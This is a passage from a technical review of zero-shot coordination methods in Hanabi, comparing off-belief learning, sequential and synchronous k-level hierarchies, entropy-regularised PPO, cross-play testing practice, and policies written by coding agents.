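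This seems to have happened when Cui and colleagues trained five levels by the ordinary method and cross-play scores peaked at level 3. Their figures imply that self-play scores kept rising, from about 24.2 at level 3 to 24.3 at level 5. The fall in cross-play over those levels is no larger than its standard error, but the gap between the two scores grew from 0.4% to 1.3% of the self-play score.

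Errors can also build up from level to level because each belief model learns from different games than the ones it has to interpret. Where the model's predictions are wrong, the new policy learns slightly wrong values for its actions. The next belief model then learns the resulting mistakes as part of how partners play. In Cui and colleagues' two-life test, with ordinary training and impossible hands rejected, the difference between self-play and cross-play grew from 0.8% at level 1 to 2.2% at level 2 and 3.3% at level 3.

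Rare situations, like the lamp signals in the cat-and-dog game, are the most vulnerable because they provide little training data. Hu and colleagues suggest countering this with a higher temperature or stronger regularisation. The released Hanabi agents show the same weakness. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* reports that different runs largely agreed on common situations and disagreed most in situations that made up less than 1% of plays. The standard deviation of the convention gap across runs also grew, from 0.6 percentage points at level 2 to 1.5 at level 5.

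The best level also depends on the partner. The same study paired agents from different levels, including level 5, which Hu and colleagues released but did not report in their paper. A level-1 agent averaged 21.09 with a copy of itself and 21.37 with a level-2 agent, but only 19.33 with a level-5 agent. The level-5 agent kept playing cards right after colour hints, although a level-1 partner doesn't reserve those hints for playable cards. These plays failed 13% of the time, compared with less than 1% when both agents were at level 5.

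Levels 2 to 5 worked together much better. Even levels 2 and 5 averaged 22.84 across all combinations of five runs each, which suggests that higher levels mostly extend the conventions of lower ones instead of replacing them. Level 2 is therefore a safer choice than level 5 if a partner might take hints literally, though it scores about a point lower with more sophisticated partners.

The average of 1.5 reasoning steps that Camerer and colleagues measured in people doesn't translate directly into a number of levels, because the two hierarchies define level 1 differently. Tests with human proxies didn't identify a single best level either, since level 4 was the best of the four original levels with two players but level 2 was the best with three.

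Adding levels also doesn't produce every useful convention. Experienced players sometimes hint at one card to get their partner to play a different one, but none of the five released levels learned to use such hints reliably. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* suggests that a hierarchy built on a fixed base policy may be unable to express these hints, in which case training more levels would not help.

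## Training a k-level hierarchy: one level at a time, all at once, and with a best response

K-level training predates off-belief learning and also adds reasoning one step at a time, but it makes a simpler assumption. A level-k agent assumes that its partner's past and future moves all come from level k − 1. It can therefore learn by playing ordinary games with the level k − 1 agent, without a belief model or sampled hands. The first attempts to use k-level training in Hanabi failed.

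### The first attempts

Hu and colleagues describe these attempts in an appendix to the 2020 other-play paper. K-level reasoning and cognitive hierarchies had produced humanlike decisions in other settings, and the researchers expected both to discourage arbitrary conventions. They started with an agent that moves at random and finished training each level before starting the next. Each k-level agent trained with the agent directly below it, while each agent in the cognitive hierarchy trained with all the agents below it.

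Random partners soon lose all three lives, which normally wipes out the team's points, so the researchers changed the training reward to let teams keep them. The scores over three runs were still very low:

| Level | K-level, self-play | K-level, cross-play | Cognitive hierarchy, self-play | Cognitive hierarchy, cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
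| 3 | 3.24 | 2.99 | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 2.57 | 1.71 | 5.89 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 7.27 | 6.14 | 7.22 | 2.04 |

The researchers continued the k-level hierarchy to level 10, but the extra levels did not help. The cross-play score went up and down, with every odd level doing better than the even level after it. It reached 6.87 at level 9 and fell to 2.05 at level 10. The cognitive hierarchy took several days to train, while other-play agents on the same hardware reached 23 points in self-play in less than 20 hours.

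A third method trained four agents at the same time in random pairs. Two such populations averaged about 23.5 points within each group and about 20 when mixed. The mixed score was this high mainly because the agents rarely gave colour hints. The two populations used those hints in different ways, and neither treated the five colours alike.

Hu and colleagues concluded that they should have expected these results, because all three methods must fail in the lever game, whose nine best levers are interchangeable.

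### One algorithm, several sets of partners

Cui and colleagues returned to the idea in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Their level 0 picks uniformly among the legal moves. The program for each higher level runs the same loop:

1. Fetch the level's own policy and its partners' policies from a central server.
2. Play games with those partners and use Q-learning to move the policy towards a best response.
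3. After every 50 updates, send the new policy to the server and fetch the partners' latest versions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the time is up.

When the levels train one after another, which Cui and colleagues call sequential training, the partner has already finished training, so step 3 changes nothing. In synchronous training, all levels start from random network weights and learn at the same time.

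| Method | Partners | Machines | Time for five levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential k-level | Level k − 1, finished | 1 | 5 days |
| Synchronous k-level | Level k − 1, still learning | 5 | 24 hours |
| Synchronous cognitive hierarchy | A mixture of lower levels, still learning | 5 | 24 hours |
| Synchronous k-level with a best response | For the extra agent, levels 0 to 5, mostly 4 and 5 | 6 | 24 hours |

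The last method, abbreviated SyKLRBR, adds one agent that trains with the whole hierarchy and then serves as the final player. The table assumes that this agent has its own machine, as each level does. Each machine has 30 processor cores and two GPUs, one for playing games and one for learning.

Sequential and synchronous k-level training both use 120 machine-hours, so training the levels together finishes sooner but doesn't reduce the computation. Each level trains for 24 hours under both methods, so extra training time can't explain a difference between the methods' scores.

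Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had already trained levels in parallel in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, using a method they called a deep cognitive hierarchy. They fixed the number of levels in advance and ran a separate process for each player at each level. Each process saved its policy to a shared disk and trained against slightly outdated copies of the others' policies. The program also learned how often to train with each partner, whereas Cui and colleagues fix these proportions beforehand. Lanctot and colleagues wanted to save time, because an agent that starts from scratch at each new level has to relearn basic skills that the previous level's agent already had.

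### What each level learns

Cui and colleagues trained every hierarchy five times. The table shows cross-play scores, with a score of zero for losing all three lives:

| Level | Sequential k-level | Synchronous k-level | Synchronous cognitive hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.82 | 4.55 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 10.08 | 15.67 | 15.79 |
| 3 | 13.10 | 20.67 | 19.51 |
| 4 | 14.18 | 21.05 | 20.57 |
| 5 | 17.17 | 22.14 | 21.42 |

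The best response to the synchronous k-level hierarchy scored 23.29.

Level 1 scores about 4 in all three hierarchies, compared with almost 21 for level 1 of off-belief learning. Both kinds of agent rely on grounded information, but only off-belief training assumes that the partner will act on a hint. A level-1 agent in a k-level hierarchy may give a hint as a harmless way to pass the turn, but it has no reason to prefer one hint over another. Two such agents therefore get little useful information about their own hands.

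Lack of practice may also lower the level-1 score. With its random training partner, the agent averages only 0.03 points, so it almost never experiences a game that is going well. Cui and colleagues point out that this problem affects the whole hierarchy, since each level trains with a weaker partner than the ones it later meets. They left it for future work, and their later paper *Off-Team Learning* is about unfamiliar situations.

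A level-2 agent benefits from giving useful hints, because its level-1 partner will play a card it knows to be playable. But it gains little from inferring a purpose behind the hints it receives, because that partner chooses them almost arbitrarily. Level 3 is the first level to train with a partner that hints with a purpose. This is consistent with the scores under synchronous training, which rise most at levels 2 and 3.

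Off-belief learning needs only two levels to reach about the same cross-play score, 23.24, as five k-level agents and a best response achieved together.

Synchronous training explains only part of the improvement since 2020. At level 5, the score for sequential k-level training rose 11 points, from 6.14 in the first attempt to 17.17 in the new one. Training the levels together added another five. The newer experiments also ran 6,400 games in parallel and used the public-memory network from *Learned Belief Search*. These two changes may account for much of the 11-point gain, but no experiment separates their effects.

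### Overfitting to a finished partner

The usual comparison of self-play with cross-play does not reveal the weakness of sequential training, because self-play here pairs an agent with a copy of itself, while a level-5 agent trains only with a level-4 agent. At level 5, the sequential agents averaged 16.97 in self-play and 17.17 in cross-play, so by this comparison they seem to have no private conventions. A better test is to pair a level-5 agent with its own level-4 partner and then with level-4 agents from other runs.

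| Level | Sequential, partner from same run | Sequential, partner from another run | Synchronous, partner from same run | Synchronous, partner from another run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.66 | 7.15 | 9.95 | 9.81 |
| 3 | 17.99 | 12.62 | 19.27 | 18.85 |
| 4 | 21.41 | 15.48 | 22.61 | 22.45 |
| 5 | 22.77 | 17.04 | 23.47 | 23.16 |

In each row, the partner is one level below the agent. From level 3 up, the sequential agents lose between five and six points when the partner comes from another run. The synchronous agents lose less than half a point.

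Much of the sequential agents' drop in score comes from games in which the players lose all their lives. This happened in 0.4% of games when a sequential level-5 agent played with its own level-4 partner, but in 19.8% when it played with level-4 agents from other runs. For synchronous agents, the rates were 0.4% and 0.6%. If the other games had scored as well as usual, the additional games lost this way would account for about 4.4 of the 5.7 points the sequential agents lost. The error given for the 19.8% is ±18.0 percentage points, however, so some pairings must have done far worse than others.

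Cui and colleagues also looked at the values the network assigned to each move when an agent lost the last life. In more than 90% of cases, it gave the fatal play a positive value and gave discarding and hinting negative values. A misread hint could explain why a play looked too good but not why a safe discard looked harmful, so the agent had probably reached a kind of situation that its training did not cover.

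Private signals can develop even when the partner is no longer learning, probably because the level-1 agent is indifferent between some hints. A trained network almost never gives two moves exactly the same value, so tiny errors decide which hint it chooses. If those errors depend on the cards in the partner's hand, the hints accidentally carry information about those cards. A level-2 agent that plays with the same level-1 agent for 24 hours can learn to use that information, and level 3 can build on the result. Another run has different errors and ends up with different signals.

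Hu and colleagues saw something similar in the cat-and-dog game when they trained a cognitive hierarchy for the off-belief learning paper. At level 1, Alice bailed out, which matches the exact calculation. Higher levels immediately used the lamp as a code and never settled on removing the wall. Teams that paired agents from different runs earned either 10 or −10, depending on whether their codes matched.

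These ties also weaken a theoretical argument for k-level training. Cui and colleagues note that, in principle, the choice of level 0 determines the whole hierarchy, so two designers who use the same random player should get compatible agents. That is true only if every level has a single best response. Off-belief learning avoids this problem in theory because its softmax rule specifies how to choose between moves of equal value.

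### Why a changing partner might help

Synchronous training doesn't affect level 1, because its random partner never changes. Level 2 is the first level affected, because it trains with a level-1 agent that is still learning. Cui and colleagues think that training with a changing partner acts as regularisation, meaning it stops an agent from fitting the details of one partner too closely. They give two reasons, both depending on the partner behaving more randomly over training as a whole than at the end.

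At the start, the networks give all moves almost the same value, so the policies are close to random, and they become less random as they learn. The average policy across several versions of a partner has higher entropy, or more randomness, than the individual policies have on average. For example, if one version always hints red for a certain card and a later one always hints 3, an agent that plays equally often with both sees each hint half the time.

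The first benefit is that a less predictable partner leads the agent into more kinds of situations during training, so fewer are new to it when it plays with an unfamiliar partner. This would explain why the synchronous agents so rarely lost all their lives with partners from other runs.

The second benefit is that the partner's moves carry less information. Suppose that a finished partner names a green card's colour 60% of the time if the card is playable and 20% of the time if it isn't. An earlier version named it 40% of the time in either case. The starting probability that the card is playable is 30%, as before, and the other figures are invented. An agent that trained only with the finished partner would, after hearing "green", put the probability at

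0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%.

An agent that trained equally with both versions would use the average rates of 50% and 30%, and get

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 42%.

The second agent stays closer to the 30% that card counting gives, so it has to rely more on grounded information.

To test this, Cui and colleagues trained one belief model on games played by the final level-1 policy and another on games played by a set of ten versions saved during training. They compared the models by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the cards a player holds. It was 1.58 ± 0.01 for the final policy and 1.70 ± 0.01 for the set. If these figures are per card and in natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of 21% and 18% for the correct card.

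This confirms that a set of level-1 versions is harder to read than the final version alone. It leaves several steps of the explanation unproved:

- The test used only level-1 policies, from three runs. It therefore concerns the partners that level 2 trains with. Higher up, Cui and colleagues found that the partners changed less, so the effect may be weaker there.
- The belief models didn't play. Nothing in the test connects the difference of 0.12 to the five points gained at level 5.
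- The experiments do not separate the two benefits. One way to do so would be to train each level sequentially against saved versions of the level below. Another would be to keep the finished partner and make some of its moves random.
- A real agent meets the versions in order, and its program stores only the most recent 131,072 games. The nearly random early partners drop out of the training data well before the end. They can affect the final policy only through what the network still retains from that time.

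Evidence from other games is mixed. Lanctot and colleagues tested their hierarchies in laser tag, where two agents move around a grid they can only partly see and score by hitting each other with a beam. When agents trained in the usual way played against agents from other runs, their combined reward fell by 34%, 63% or 72%, depending on the map. With ten-level hierarchies, it fell by 5.5%, 8.2% and 15%. Five levels did almost as well as ten on the map with the largest loss.

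These experiments show that a hierarchy can make agents less dependent on their training partners outside Hanabi, although the players in laser tag are opponents. They don't show that the benefit comes from training the levels together, because they compared the hierarchy with ordinary training. Lanctot and colleagues compared the parallel hierarchy with a version that adds one policy at a time, using a small version of poker. In the two-player game, the parallel hierarchy stopped improving at a point further from equilibrium, possibly because its processes used outdated copies of each other's policies.

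Forkel and colleagues provide stronger evidence that randomness matters, because their self-play agents used no hierarchy. Increasing the weight of the reward for random behaviour from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score hardly changed. After training, the agents always took the most probable move under their policy.

Too much randomness can do harm, as Forkel and colleagues illustrate with a cat-and-dog game in which showing Bob the pet carries a penalty of 8. Enough randomness to stop the players from forming a code also makes Bob unreliable when he can see the pet. Alice then prefers to bail out, for much the same reason as a level-1 Alice who expects a random partner.

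### Training with a mixture of levels

At level 5, the synchronous cognitive hierarchy scored 21.42 in cross-play, 0.72 points less than the synchronous k-level hierarchy. It draws each agent's partners from the lower levels using a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, and includes the random level 0 only when training level 1. Cui and colleagues report that a level-5 agent plays 37% of its games with level 1, 37% with level 2, 20% with level 3 and 6% with level 4, but their formula gives about 33%, 33%, 22% and 11%. Either way, at least two thirds of the partners come from levels 1 and 2.

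Cui and colleagues think this holds the agent back in two ways. It gets little practice with skilled partners, even at the top of the hierarchy. It also can't tell whether a hint comes from a level-3 partner, who probably meant something by it, or a level-1 partner, who didn't. Hints are therefore less reliable, and the agent has less reason to give them.

The scores at levels 2 and 3 are consistent with this explanation. In both hierarchies, level 1 trains with the random agent and level 2 trains only with level 1, so the methods are identical up to that point. Their level 2 scores are almost the same, at 15.79 and 15.67. The cognitive hierarchy falls behind at level 3, the first level that trains with a mixture of partners.

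The extra agent in SyKLRBR also trains with a mixture of partners, but mostly with those near the top of the k-level hierarchy. It plays 37% of its games with level 5, 37% with level 4, 18% with level 3, 6% with level 2 and the rest with levels 1 and 0. It has to cope with several kinds of partner, most of which give useful hints. Cui and colleagues suggest that it can work out during a game what kind of partner it has and adjust.

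The best response scored 23.40 in self-play and 23.29 in cross-play, compared with 22.29 and 22.14 for level 5. It also did better with a human proxy and with agents trained by other methods. But it adds both another step of reasoning and a wider range of partners. Going from level 4 to level 5 had raised cross-play by 1.09 points, almost as much as the best response added. Some of the gain might therefore have come from the extra step of reasoning, but Cui and colleagues do not report a sixth k-level agent that would test this.

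*ConventionPlay* (2026) also ends its hierarchy with a best response to all the lower levels, but its level-0 partners follow fixed conventions instead of moving at random, and its level-1 partners can adapt. The top agent learns to follow an inflexible partner's convention and to steer a flexible partner towards a better one.

In *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the levels are steps within a single update to a team's policies. Each agent adjusts its policy in response to the changes its teammates are about to make, and the teammates work out those changes in the same way. This is meant to help teams learn to coordinate faster in StarCraft and simulated robot control. The agents train together, so this use of k-level reasoning doesn't address coordination with unfamiliar partners.

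### What k-level training requires

K-level training's main practical advantage is that the agents only need to play complete games from the beginning. It doesn't require the resettable simulator that off-belief learning needs or the list of symmetries that other-play needs, so designers can use it for tasks that have no symmetries or whose symmetries they don't know. They still need a fast simulator, since each of Cui and colleagues' machines ran thousands of games at once.

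A k-level hierarchy requires designers to agree on more details than off-belief learning does. In off-belief learning, any base policy that ignores private information leads to the same first level, but Hu and colleagues point out that the exact choice of level 0 in a k-level hierarchy can change the final policy. A random partner who usually plays a card will lose the team's lives within a few turns, while one who usually discards gives the agent time to play its own cards, so the best response to each is different. For SyKLRBR, designers must also agree on the number of levels and how often the extra agent plays with each one.

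Forkel and colleagues' self-play method also needs no resettable simulator or list of symmetries. Its cross-play score in two-player Hanabi, 24.45, is more than a point higher than SyKLRBR's, and one agent takes a little over 40 hours to train on a single GPU. In the Yokai benchmark, however, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the reward for randomness was so strong that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

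## Testing with independently trained agents

Ordinary self-play with extra randomness gets higher cross-play scores than the specialised methods in two-player Hanabi. Whether it is the better method depends on what cross-play scores measure.

### Running a cross-play test

A two-player test has four steps:

1. Train the same algorithm several times. Each run uses a different random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the chance events during training.
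2. Pair the first player from every run with the second player from every run, including its own.
3. Put the average scores in a grid, with a row for each first player and a column for each second player.
4. Average the diagonal to get the self-play score and all the other cells to get the cross-play score.

The grid below shows three self-play runs of the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice uses a lamp to tell Bob which pet she sees. In runs A and C "on" means cat, and in run B it means dog.

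| Alice from | Bob from run A | Bob from run B | Bob from run C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run A | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Run B | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Run C | 10 | −10 | 10 |

The self-play score is 10 and the cross-play score is −3.3. With many runs the cross-play score would be 0, but three runs can't produce that score. All three use the same code a quarter of the time, which gives 10. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives −3.3.

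Most Hanabi studies use only four to six training runs per method, and playing more games per pair doesn't make up for having so few. Forkel and colleagues can play 5,000 games in about a quarter of a second, so luck in the deal already hardly affects their results.

The usual formula can understate the standard error because each agent appears in several cells of the cross-play table. Forkel and colleagues recommend using each run in only one pair, which gives just two independent measurements from four runs. They kept the usual formula for their main Hanabi table, partly because more runs would have taken too much compute.

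Their results show how much a small sample can mislead. They report two sets of four ordinary self-play runs, both with little added randomness and the same listed settings. One set averaged 15.45 in cross-play, with a stated standard error of 1.89, and the other averaged 22.78, with a stated standard error of 0.79. These errors are far too small to explain the difference.

A few bad runs can affect most pairings. Wolski and colleagues found that three of the eight agents from one version of their program were noticeably weaker than the rest, so 18 of the 28 possible pairs (64%) included a weak agent. They therefore use each agent once per comparison, which makes the error bars more accurate. A randomly chosen pair is still just as likely to include a weak agent, so only more runs make the average more reliable.

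A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores means that separate runs of one algorithm produce compatible agents, but those agents may still play badly. Two random players have no gap, and with one of Forkel and colleagues' settings, agents scored 10.07 both with their own partners and with partners from other runs. Agents with a small gap may also fail with partners of a different kind, so *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* treats a high cross-play score as necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination.

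### Ordinary self-play with a larger entropy bonus

Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent treats its partner as part of the environment. During training, the agent gets a bonus for choosing unpredictably:

bonus = α × H, where H = −Σ_a π(a | τ) ln π(a | τ).

H is the entropy of the agent's choice. It is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and about 3 when it picks evenly among 20 actions. The entropy coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. At α = 0.05, the bonus is at most about 0.15 per move, while a successfully played card earns 1.

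The table compares this method with off-belief learning (OBL). The split network, the type OBL uses, has a memory that reads only public information.

| Method | Two players, self-play | Two players, cross-play | Three players, self-play | Three players, cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, α = 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| PPO, α = 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| PPO, α = 0.05, split network | 24.49 | 24.46 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
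| OBL, new version, level 6 (two players) or 4 (three) | 24.35 | 24.30 | 24.48 | 24.47 |
| OBL, original version, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |

With two players, PPO beats the new version of OBL by 0.15 points with either network. With three players, the new OBL beats PPO with an ordinary memory but scores slightly lower than PPO with the split network. With three players, the new OBL also scores 1.45 points more than the original at the same level. Much of PPO's apparent lead over the 2021 agents therefore comes from better training in general.

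The difference in training time is larger. On one Nvidia L40S GPU, a two-player PPO run took over 40 hours and the six OBL levels took over 240. With three players, PPO took over 60 hours and four levels of OBL took over 240. Forkel and colleagues did not train OBL for four or five players because of the compute required. PPO with the split network reached cross-play scores of 24.30 with four players and 23.59 with five. It needed α = 0.08 to do so; at α = 0.01, mixed teams of four or five scored about 0.3.

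These times don't include the search for a good coefficient. Forkel and colleagues tried ten values with four runs each, which adds up to more than 1,600 GPU-hours for one network. They then trained four new agents at the chosen value so that a lucky set of runs would not inflate the result.

Another PPO setting that matters is λ, which controls how much the agent relies on the rewards it received rather than on its own forecasts of future reward. At α = 0.05, the cross-play score was 24.48 with λ at 0.9, but 16.18 at 0.8 and 14.96 at 1. Forkel and colleagues suggest that at low λ the forecasts can be biased towards one colour by accident, and the agent then learns the same bias.

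Agents trained with different coefficients worked together almost perfectly when both values were high and close to each other, so two designers don't need to choose exactly the same one. Networks that remembered only their latest observation needed much higher coefficients than networks with a longer memory.

### Why randomness can make separate runs agree

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for the entropy coefficient, above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point. That policy treats interchangeable things alike, such as the five colours in Hanabi.

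The proof identifies the policies at which training can come to rest. They satisfy

π(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ) / α) / Σ_b exp(Q(b | τ) / α).

This is the softmax rule of off-belief learning with α in place of the temperature T. The two methods differ in how they calculate Q, the expected future reward. Off-belief learning assumes that π0 chose the past moves, so there is only one solution at any temperature above zero. Self-play assumes that π itself chose them. If Alice slightly favours a code, Bob gains by favouring it too, which gives Alice a reason to favour it more. A large α weakens each response, so above the threshold a small preference dies out instead of growing.

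The theorem covers an idealised learner that stores a separate number for every action after every history and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to ordinary training, which uses finite steps and noisy estimates. Forkel and colleagues withdrew the extension after finding a mistake in its proof, though they still think it holds. The evidence for neural networks playing Hanabi therefore comes from experiments.

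The bonus's effect also depends on how the program applies it. PPO rewards randomness only in the current choice, while some other methods also reward agents for reaching situations where they can act randomly later. Forkel and colleagues built a game in which this second kind of bonus encourages a code, because agreeing on it leads to an extra round with ten equally good actions. No coefficient, however large, guarantees agreement in that game.

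The theorem doesn't guarantee a good score either, since a policy above the threshold may be nearly random. Forkel and colleagues therefore make each agent take its most probable action after training. This works well if the agent has learned which action is best but still chooses it only some of the time.

### A game in which the entropy bonus fails

In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game, Bob gets 1 for bailing out, the same as Alice. When showing Bob the pet reduces the reward by 3, training with high entropy leads to the best policy without a code, in which Alice shows him the pet, he names it and they earn 7. When showing it reduces the reward by 8, the best such policy earns 2, but training with high entropy leads Alice to bail out for 1.

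The softmax formula explains the failure. Suppose Alice's use of the lamp leans slightly towards a code, so that Bob's belief that the pet is a cat moves a little above 50% when the lamp is on. He becomes slightly more likely to guess cat, and Alice responds to that. To a close approximation, one round of these responses multiplies the original lean by

200 / [α² × (2 + e^(1/α))].

The lean shrinks only if this factor is below 1, which requires α to be above about 8. This matches the experiments with the cheaper wall, where Bob still guessed a pet from the lamp at α = 7.9 but not at 8.1. The cost of showing the pet does not appear in the factor, so the limit is the same in both versions.

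At α = 8, a Bob who can see the pet names it correctly 71% of the time, bails out 23% of the time and names the wrong pet 6% of the time. His turn is worth about 6.8. If showing him the pet lowers the reward by 3, Alice expects 3.8 from doing so and prefers it to bailing out. If it lowers the reward by 8, she expects −1.2 and prefers to bail out. In that case she would show him the pet only if α were below about 4, but at those values the agents use the lamp as a code, so no value of α solves both problems.

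Off-belief learning should still earn 2 at a low temperature. Neither Forkel and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report running it on this version, so this value is derived from the off-belief operator. As in the original game, Bob learns nothing from the lamp and bails out, which earns 1 here, but he names the pet if he can see it. Alice compares 1 for bailing out, 1 for using the lamp and 10 − 8 = 2 for showing him the pet, so she shows it. Her temperature must also be below about 4, but it can be as low as she likes because Bob learns nothing from the lamp at any temperature.

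Off-belief learning doesn't have this advantage in every game. In another of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two players choose one of three options at the same time. They earn 3 for matching on either of the first two, 2 for matching on the third and nothing otherwise. The first two options are interchangeable, so strangers should choose the third and earn 2. Agents trained with high entropy split their choices between the first two and earn 1.5 on average.

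Off-belief learning also picks one of the first two options if one player formally moves first without the other seeing the move. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so either of those options is worth 1 and the third only 0.67. The first player expects this and also picks one of the first two. Other-play, which relabels the options during training, picks the third.

### Partners trained by other algorithms

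Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with two partners that had different hinting habits. Rank Bot mostly uses rank hints to mark playable cards. They produced Color Bot by giving extra reward for colour hints early in training. The table combines their results with those of Cui and colleagues for k-level training.

| Agent | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other-play | 22.81 | 4.05 |
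| OBL level 1 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| OBL level 2 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| OBL level 3 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| OBL level 4 | 14.46 | 21.78 |
| Synchronous k-level, level 5 | 15.90 | 17.21 |
| SyKLRBR | 17.01 | 17.62 |

Rank Bot came from one of the same five other-play runs, so the other-play agents' high score with it does not measure how well they play with agents trained by a different method. With Color Bot, the other-play agents scored only 4.05.

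Higher levels of OBL keep scoring better with Color Bot but score worse with Rank Bot after level 2. This fits the convention these levels develop, in which a colour hint marks a playable card, since Color Bot uses a similar rule. SyKLRBR, the best response trained with a whole k-level hierarchy, does about equally well with both bots, perhaps because it trained with several kinds of partner.

The table omits the sequential k-level hierarchy because the two papers give conflicting scores for it. Hu and colleagues report 14.80 with Rank Bot and 12.36 with Color Bot, while Cui and colleagues report the same scores swapped. Each score has a standard error of more than 1.4, so it matters little which version is correct.

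In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) ran a much larger test, with 128 agents from nine algorithms. Every agent played 2,500 games with every other, nearly 41 million games in all. Their inter-algorithm cross-play score is an agent's average score with agents from the other eight algorithms. Another score counts only games with agents from three methods that were not designed for unfamiliar partners: independent Q-learning, value decomposition networks (which train a team on the sum of its members' value estimates) and the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD).

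| Algorithm | Own algorithm, other runs | Other algorithms | Three methods not designed for strangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent Q-learning | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| SAD | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with card-prediction task and other-play | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| OBL level 5 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with card-prediction task and Any-Play | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Of the nine algorithms, OBL scored highest when its agents were paired with each other and lowest when they were paired with agents trained by other algorithms. Lucas and Allen suggest that OBL agents depend on their partners having reached the same unique policy, which there is no reason to expect of agents trained by other methods. Across the nine algorithms, the correlation between cross-play scores within an algorithm and cross-play scores with other algorithms was only 0.24.

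Their own method trains two agents. At the start of each game, one receives a random number and gets a bonus if its partner can work out the number from how it plays. It therefore learns many styles of play, and the partner learns to cope with all of them. Only the partner takes part in the tests. In the cat-and-dog game, this method found the safe policy in every run when there were four possible numbers, as many as Alice has actions, but not with two, three, five or six.

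These scores depend heavily on the choice of partners. Of the 128 agents, 98 were versions of SAD, including all 24 that used Any-Play, and only five were OBL agents. Lucas and Allen acknowledge the possible bias but argue that being built on SAD did not help, because plain SAD scored only 7.3 with other algorithms. The last column shows scores with partners that often use private codes, and the best score there was only 7.4. The criticism still holds for OBL, which did worse with these partners than every other method designed for strangers.

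### Learning about a new partner

An agent that starts badly with a stranger might improve with practice. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, tested this with the methods of the time. They let each agent continue training with a partner whose policy stayed fixed, and added up the points it missed along the way:

adaptation regret after T games = Σ_t (25 − score in game t).

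OBL agents did poorly at first with partners trained by independent Q-learning or value decomposition networks, and needed millions of games to adapt. Plain Q-learning agents often adapted just as fast. With the most varied set of partners, both kinds of agent started at about the same score. Q-learning was ahead after 20,000 games, and OBL overtook it some time after 200,000. The five partners in that set included another OBL agent, which probably helped OBL's final score.

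None of these agents had practised adapting during their original training. Nekoei and colleagues measured changes to the network's weights, not what an agent can infer about its partner within a game. In their study, which did not include k-level agents, compatibility with agents trained the same way didn't make agents quick to learn about others.

### Different programs for the same algorithm

Zero-shot coordination assumes that designers share an algorithm, but each would implement it separately. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by making 22 versions of other-play with PPO. They varied settings such as λ, the starting weights and the number of network layers, and trained eight agents with each version.

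They dropped the 11 versions that scored below 5 in self-play in Yokai, a cooperative memory game. This is reasonable, since a designer would notice a low self-play score before pairing the agent with any partner. Among the remaining versions, scores did not differ measurably between partners from the same version and partners from different versions. However, the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages were 4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94, so a moderate difference is still possible.

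The versions all came from one research group and used one kind of learning algorithm, so they probably varied less than programs by independent teams would. The other-play result may also not hold for other algorithms. In Forkel and colleagues' tests of plain PPO in Hanabi, changing λ from 0.9 to 0.8 lowered cross-play scores by eight points, while self-play scores stayed above 24.

### Policies written by coding agents

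In November 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* tested a different way of producing partners. Each language model had programming tools and up to two hours to write a policy as an ordinary computer program. It was told to do well with partners that other agents had written independently, but it could test its drafts only in self-play. Each model did this six times, with differently worded prompts and no access to its earlier work.

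The researchers tested these policies with each other and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program by Hanabi enthusiasts. The bot follows the beginner level of the H-group conventions, a set of rules that many human players use. Some of the coding agents received a written guide to these rules.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
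| OBL level 4, original version | 24.12 | 23.76 | 5.19 |
| OBL level 6, new version | 24.35 | 24.32 | 5.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 19.69 | 19.43 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 |

Without the guide, the written policies scored four to five points lower than the trained networks in cross-play but far higher with the bot. The networks' near-perfect scores with other networks of the same kind were almost useless for predicting their scores with the bot. PPO, for example, had the highest cross-play score in the table but the lowest with the bot.

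With the guide, both models scored close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. This tests whether they can follow agreed conventions rather than coordinate with an unfamiliar partner, and the PPO and OBL agents had no guide. The policies also used the finesse, a hint about one card that prompts a player to play a different one. The released OBL agents never learned to use it reliably.

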